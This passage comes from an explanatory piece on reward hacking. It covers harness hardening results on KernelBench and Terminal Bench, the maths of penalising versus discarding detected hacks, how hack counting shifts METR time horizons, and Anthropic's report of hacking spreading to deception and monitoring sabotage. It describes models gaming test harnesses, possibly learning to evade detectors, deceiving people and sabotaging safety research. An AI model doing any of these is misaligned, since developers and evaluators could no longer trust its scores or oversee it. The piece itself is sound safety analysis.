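| Attacks without hints | 76% succeed | 0% |
| Honest solutions, unmodified repairs | 98% pass | 0% |
| Honest solutions, after relaxing two defences | 98% pass | 98% |

The repaired harness initially blocked every attack and every honest solution. The team had used KernelBench's reference code as the solver to save time. That code never calls the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code, so it still passed when the fixer's changes broke that function. After the team had the fixer relax the two defences responsible, honest solutions passed again and all the attacks still failed. A harness needs to be tested on honest solutions as well as attacks, because one that rejects everything also blocks every attack.

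The 0% figure also depends on counting an attack as successful only if it reported a speedup of at least 12x. An exploit that produced a false 5x speedup would count as blocked, although it could still distort training. All the attacks also targeted one task, though the 100 tasks in this part of KernelBench share the same checking code.

Access to the harness's code made a large difference. Without that access, and without shared repairs, 52% of the attacks with hints still succeeded after hardening. One exploit slowed the reference down and produced a speedup of 93,862x. Only hackers that could read the code found it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not find it in 49 attempts on the same task without access.

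Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, where the 77 tasks tested have more varied checking code. Attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, and attacks based on human-discovered exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest solutions that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%, even though a language model acted as the solver. Some of the stricter tests rejected valid solutions that took an unexpected approach.

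### Penalise, discard or repair

When a detector flags an answer as a hack during training, the developer can penalise the answer or leave it out of the update. The choice matters because detectors miss some hacks. Suppose a model writes ten hacks and the detector catches nine. If the developer discards those nine, the only hack left in the update is the one the detector missed, and its high reward encourages hacking. Penalising the nine discourages hacking, which can outweigh the effect of the missed one.

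An open-source experiment compared penalizing detected hacks with discarding them, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning to solve programming problems. The model could replace the function that tested its code. Without any defence, it hacked in 79% of test cases after training. With a perfect detector, hacking stayed at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with discarding. With imperfect detectors, hacking exceeded 20% in four runs that used discarding and one that used penalties. Each condition had just three runs, and results varied a lot between them.

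In that experiment, a correct answer in the right format earned 3.5 and a wrong one earned 0.5. The penalty for a detected hack was 3, so it also left 0.5. If the detector catches a share d of hacks, a hack earns on average

0.5 + 3 × (1 − d)

Ignoring false alarms, an honest answer that is correct with probability p earns an average reward of 0.5 + 3p. Hacking earns more on average whenever p is lower than 1 − d, the share of hacks that the detector misses. With a 90% detection rate, hacking earns more on any problem the model solves less than 10% of the time. A larger penalty would remove this incentive, but honest answers that the detector wrongly flags would also lose more reward.

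False alarms hurt training. At equal detector accuracy, models solved about 2 percentage points more problems when flagged answers were discarded than when they were penalized. One detector, a language model judge, caught 85–95% of hacks but was right only about half the time overall, so it must have flagged many honest answers. Penalizing the answers it flagged still suppressed hacking, but the model learned less about programming. When those answers were discarded instead, two of the three runs ended in hacking.

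Penalizing detected hacks also rewards any hack that escapes detection. METR warns that this may teach models to hack in subtler ways, and the Qwen experiment shows some signs of it. In runs where hacking became dominant, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training. In one of these runs, the model began to write much longer answers, which were harder for the judge to assess. There were too few runs to show that the model was learning to evade detection.

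METR prefers to use detected hacks to repair the scoring code. A repair removes the reward for every use of that exploit, including those a detector would miss. This works well for a faulty timer or a replaceable test function. Overfitting is harder to fix this way because the whole set of tests may be too narrow, with no single fault to repair.

### Scoring hacks in an evaluation

Evaluators face a similar choice about how to count hacks when they report results. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three hacks that pass the tests. Its success rate is 40% if hacks count as failures, 57% (4/7) if the evaluator excludes them, and 70% if they count as successes.

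How hacks are counted can matter far more for a time horizon, METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if hacks counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of treating hacks gave 71 hours.

A time horizon can change this much because success often falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's success rate drops by 5 percentage points each time task length doubles. If a different scoring rule raises that rate by 20 points at every length, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time increases by four doublings, a factor of 16.

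Counting hacks as failures is the best default for someone who wants working code, since a hacked solution is useless to them. However, it can understate what a model could do without hacking, which matters when evaluators want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability. Excluding hacks is only neutral if they are equally common on easy and hard tasks. The evidence Rogero reviews suggests models hack more on difficult tasks, so excluding hacks would remove many of the hardest attempts and make the model look better. According to the same review, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that harness, and METR did not consider any of the results a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

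### Spread to other behaviour

Learning to hack may also change how a model behaves outside programming tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned reward hacking became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Rogero notes that further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable, worked better. A model that hacks is then following instructions rather than learning to defy them. Researchers don't fully understand why this helps, and the method has gaps. Anthropic had given the model information about possible hacks before training, so its experiment is good evidence that learning to hack can lead to other misbehaviour, but a poor guide to how often this happens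 in ordinary training.
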